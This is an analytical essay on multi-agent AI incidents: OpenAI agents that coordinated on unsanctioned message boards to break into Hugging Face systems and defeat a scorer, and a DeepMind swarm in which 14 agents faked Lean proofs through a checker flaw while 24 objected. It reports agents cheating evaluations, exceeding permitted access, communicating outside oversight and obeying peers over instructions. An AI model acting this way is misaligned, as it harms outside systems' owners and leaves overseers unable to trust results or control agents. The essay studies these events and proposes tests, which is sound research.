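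Some agents refused. METR describes one that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out, and OpenAI quotes another that called it "clearly unethical" and said "We won't." A third agent carried on with the attack but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the board whether it could email a stranger to request data, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. But METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. A handful considered alerting a human, but none tried.

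METR reports that the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol because there were over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR warns that the summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated, which seriously weakens the evidence on whether the group acted as a unit. The investigators did not have time to check the table of motives carefully, and their remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

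METR ran one check that bears on the extra-power claim. It traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action by which an agent wrote each one, and identified a likely author for most of the rest. METR again used an AI model to do the tracing, but the result is what one would expect if the group did everything through its members.

### Four explanations

There are at least four explanations of why so many agents acted together, and more than one may be correct. The table gives a test for each.

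| Explanation | What to change | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and same incentives | Give lone agents the same tasks and budgets, with no board | They attack outside systems about as often |
| Practice with other agents in training | Train a matching model without that practice | It makes little use of a board |
| The board as a common resource | Show a lone agent a frozen copy of the board | It joins in, although nobody answers |
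| A collective with its own aim | Give members new tasks that the group's project cannot help with | They keep working on the project |

**The same model and incentives**

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Copies in the same position tend to have the same ideas. For example, one agent set up the main message board without knowing that others had started a different board about five hours earlier. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently.

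The incentives also mattered. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Nearly all the agents were copies and did not choose their tasks, so this is close to an experiment. However, hard tasks also keep agents working longer, and OpenAI says in its technical report that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part.

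OpenAI has tried one intervention. In preliminary tests after the incident, giving agents the same software and standing instructions as its customers' agents could reduce their tendency to break into outside systems more than a hundredfold. This shows that changing each agent's instructions can prevent much of the harm. It doesn't distinguish between the four explanations, because better instructions could make an agent less inclined to cheat alone, to use a board or to obey its peers.

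Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has said in interviews that the company now trains some models alongside other agents. According to Understanding AI, the company gives these models tools for messaging one another and encourages them to reach goals together. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted them. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began when models carried habits from the group training into settings where they did not have the messaging tools.

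OpenAI's evidence comes from looking back over one training run. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Other behaviours, including cheating, also changed during the run, so the rise does not show which part of the training was responsible. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports training a matching model without the practice, which would be the best test but an expensive one.

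OpenAI accidentally ran part of this test in early July, when it rebuilt the system that had hosted an earlier message board. The rebuild erased the messages, but agents were communicating again within a day of the tests resuming, so a new board could appear without the old messages. However, OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the earlier board, and erasing the messages did not erase whatever the model had learned from them.

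The board's contents still seem to have mattered. On 11 July the share of its agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%, soon after one agent found a way in and another posted a version that worked. The presence of a working method on the board is a reasonable candidate for a group-level difference-maker, since it probably did not matter which agent posted it. The timing alone can't establish that it made the difference, because new agents were also arriving and older projects had stalled.

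The most useful test would be to give a lone agent a frozen copy of the board. Vaid did something similar with planted records of cheating, and found that a lone agent would copy an accepted shortcut. If a lone agent joined an attack after reading old messages from agents that no longer existed, the information in those messages would explain most of its behavior. If it joined only when others replied, the live exchange would matter too. OpenAI has blocked access to the research model, even for its own researchers, so the test would have to use a different model.

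**A collective aim.** The agent that founded the board passed its notes to a newer agent with a larger budget, which expanded the project. The aim outlasted the first agent, but the newer agent had exactly the same task and so the same reason to carry on. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at once, including the main coordinators of the attack, and activity fell. Because other agents stopped too, we can't tell whether the rest of the group would have replaced the coordinators.

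OpenAI's best evidence for a collective aim is that some agents stopped considering their own tasks and looked for access or information that might be useful to everyone. But an agent can want to help a group that has no aim of its own. A group aim would be more convincing if it differed from what the members wanted, as a group's verdict can differ from its members' opinions. Here the project's aim was to get past the scorer, and nearly all the members whose motives METR classified were interested in the scorer anyway. The first three explanations seem able to account for most of what happened, and nobody has tested whether the fourth explains anything more.

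### Fourteen cheats and 24 objectors

A Google DeepMind paper dated September 2026, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, shows how much a collective description of a smaller swarm can leave out. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues gave 100 agents a set of 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. As tbreak reports, all the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and could share their work in a common library.

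Researchers told 100 DeepMind agents not to cheat, but 14% did, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One agent found a flaw in the checker, and within 27 minutes fake proofs had filled all the problems that were still open. Another 24 agents objected. Without human prompting, they audited the fake proofs, warned their peers, boycotted the task or filed complaints.

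"The swarm cheated" is therefore false as a summary of what the agents did. Of the 100 agents, 14 cheated, 24 objected, and at least 62 did neither. But "the swarm's results were worthless for the problems that were still open" could be true, because a small minority was enough to produce such results for all of them. That description matters to someone who wants to use the proofs. Preventing the next case requires knowing about both the cheats and the objectors, since a change that silenced the objectors would make matters worse.

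The shared model cannot explain why the agents behaved in opposite ways, because all 100 ran on it with the same instructions. Something else must have differed, such as what each agent had read in the library, what it was working on when the fake proofs appeared, or chance. To investigate, the researchers could save the state of the swarm just before the first cheat and restart it several times. If different agents cheated each time but their number stayed about the same, that number would depend on the situation rather than on particular agents. The researchers could then vary what the agents see in the library and check whether the number of cheaters changes.

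The gap between the 14% here and the 90% at Hugging Face doesn't show that Gemini agents are more honest. The two groups had different models, tasks and budgets, and many of OpenAI's agents had tasks that nobody could complete.

### Swarm, tribe and collective

SC Media UK's headline *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* uses "colluded" to mean something like an agreement. The word fits better here than it does for most pricing programs, because many of the agents made requests and kept promises. But the number is too high, because it includes every agent that used the board, even those that worked together on the intended solution to a task. Those agents broke the rule about working alone, but they weren't planning to fool the scorer.

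OpenAI's technical report calls the group an "automated agent collective". Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, uses "ad hoc collective" in discussing how communication helps agents band together. "Ad hoc" is useful because it indicates that the group formed for the occasion, without implying a shared mind. Critics of "swarm" complain that the word makes a technical development sound frightening or alive. Understanding AI defends the word, saying the agents were mostly clones working together. That description of the agents is fair, but clones can disagree, as DeepMind's did.

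Other images imply more. The AI researcher David Krueger compares the agents to a hive with one mind, and the psychologist Michael Morris compares them to tribes. The records are evidence against a single mind. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could tell who had written them. Parts of a single mind would hardly need to do that. "Tribe" fits the customs that agents picked up from one another and their willingness to help strangers on the same board, but it also suggests lasting membership, and many of these agents existed for only a few days.

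The defence publication War on the Rocks has warned against anthropomorphism. The warning applies well to "sacrifice" and "loyalty", which suggest feelings and a real loss when the agent may only have judged its task hopeless. It applies less well to "assignment" and "veto". Other agents often stopped when one posted a veto, so an observer who avoided the word would still need a way to describe a message with that effect.

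The agents' use of "swarm" and "collective" is poor evidence that the group had a mind, since they learned both words from human writing. But the words may have affected what they did. The volunteer that reasoned "We should obey collective" was responding to a description of the group, and it might have refused the same request from "three other agents". An experimenter could test this by changing only the description in the message, from "the collective" to "three other agents", and counting how many agents agree to each version. If fewer agreed to the second, the description would be one of the causes, through its effect on each agent that read it.
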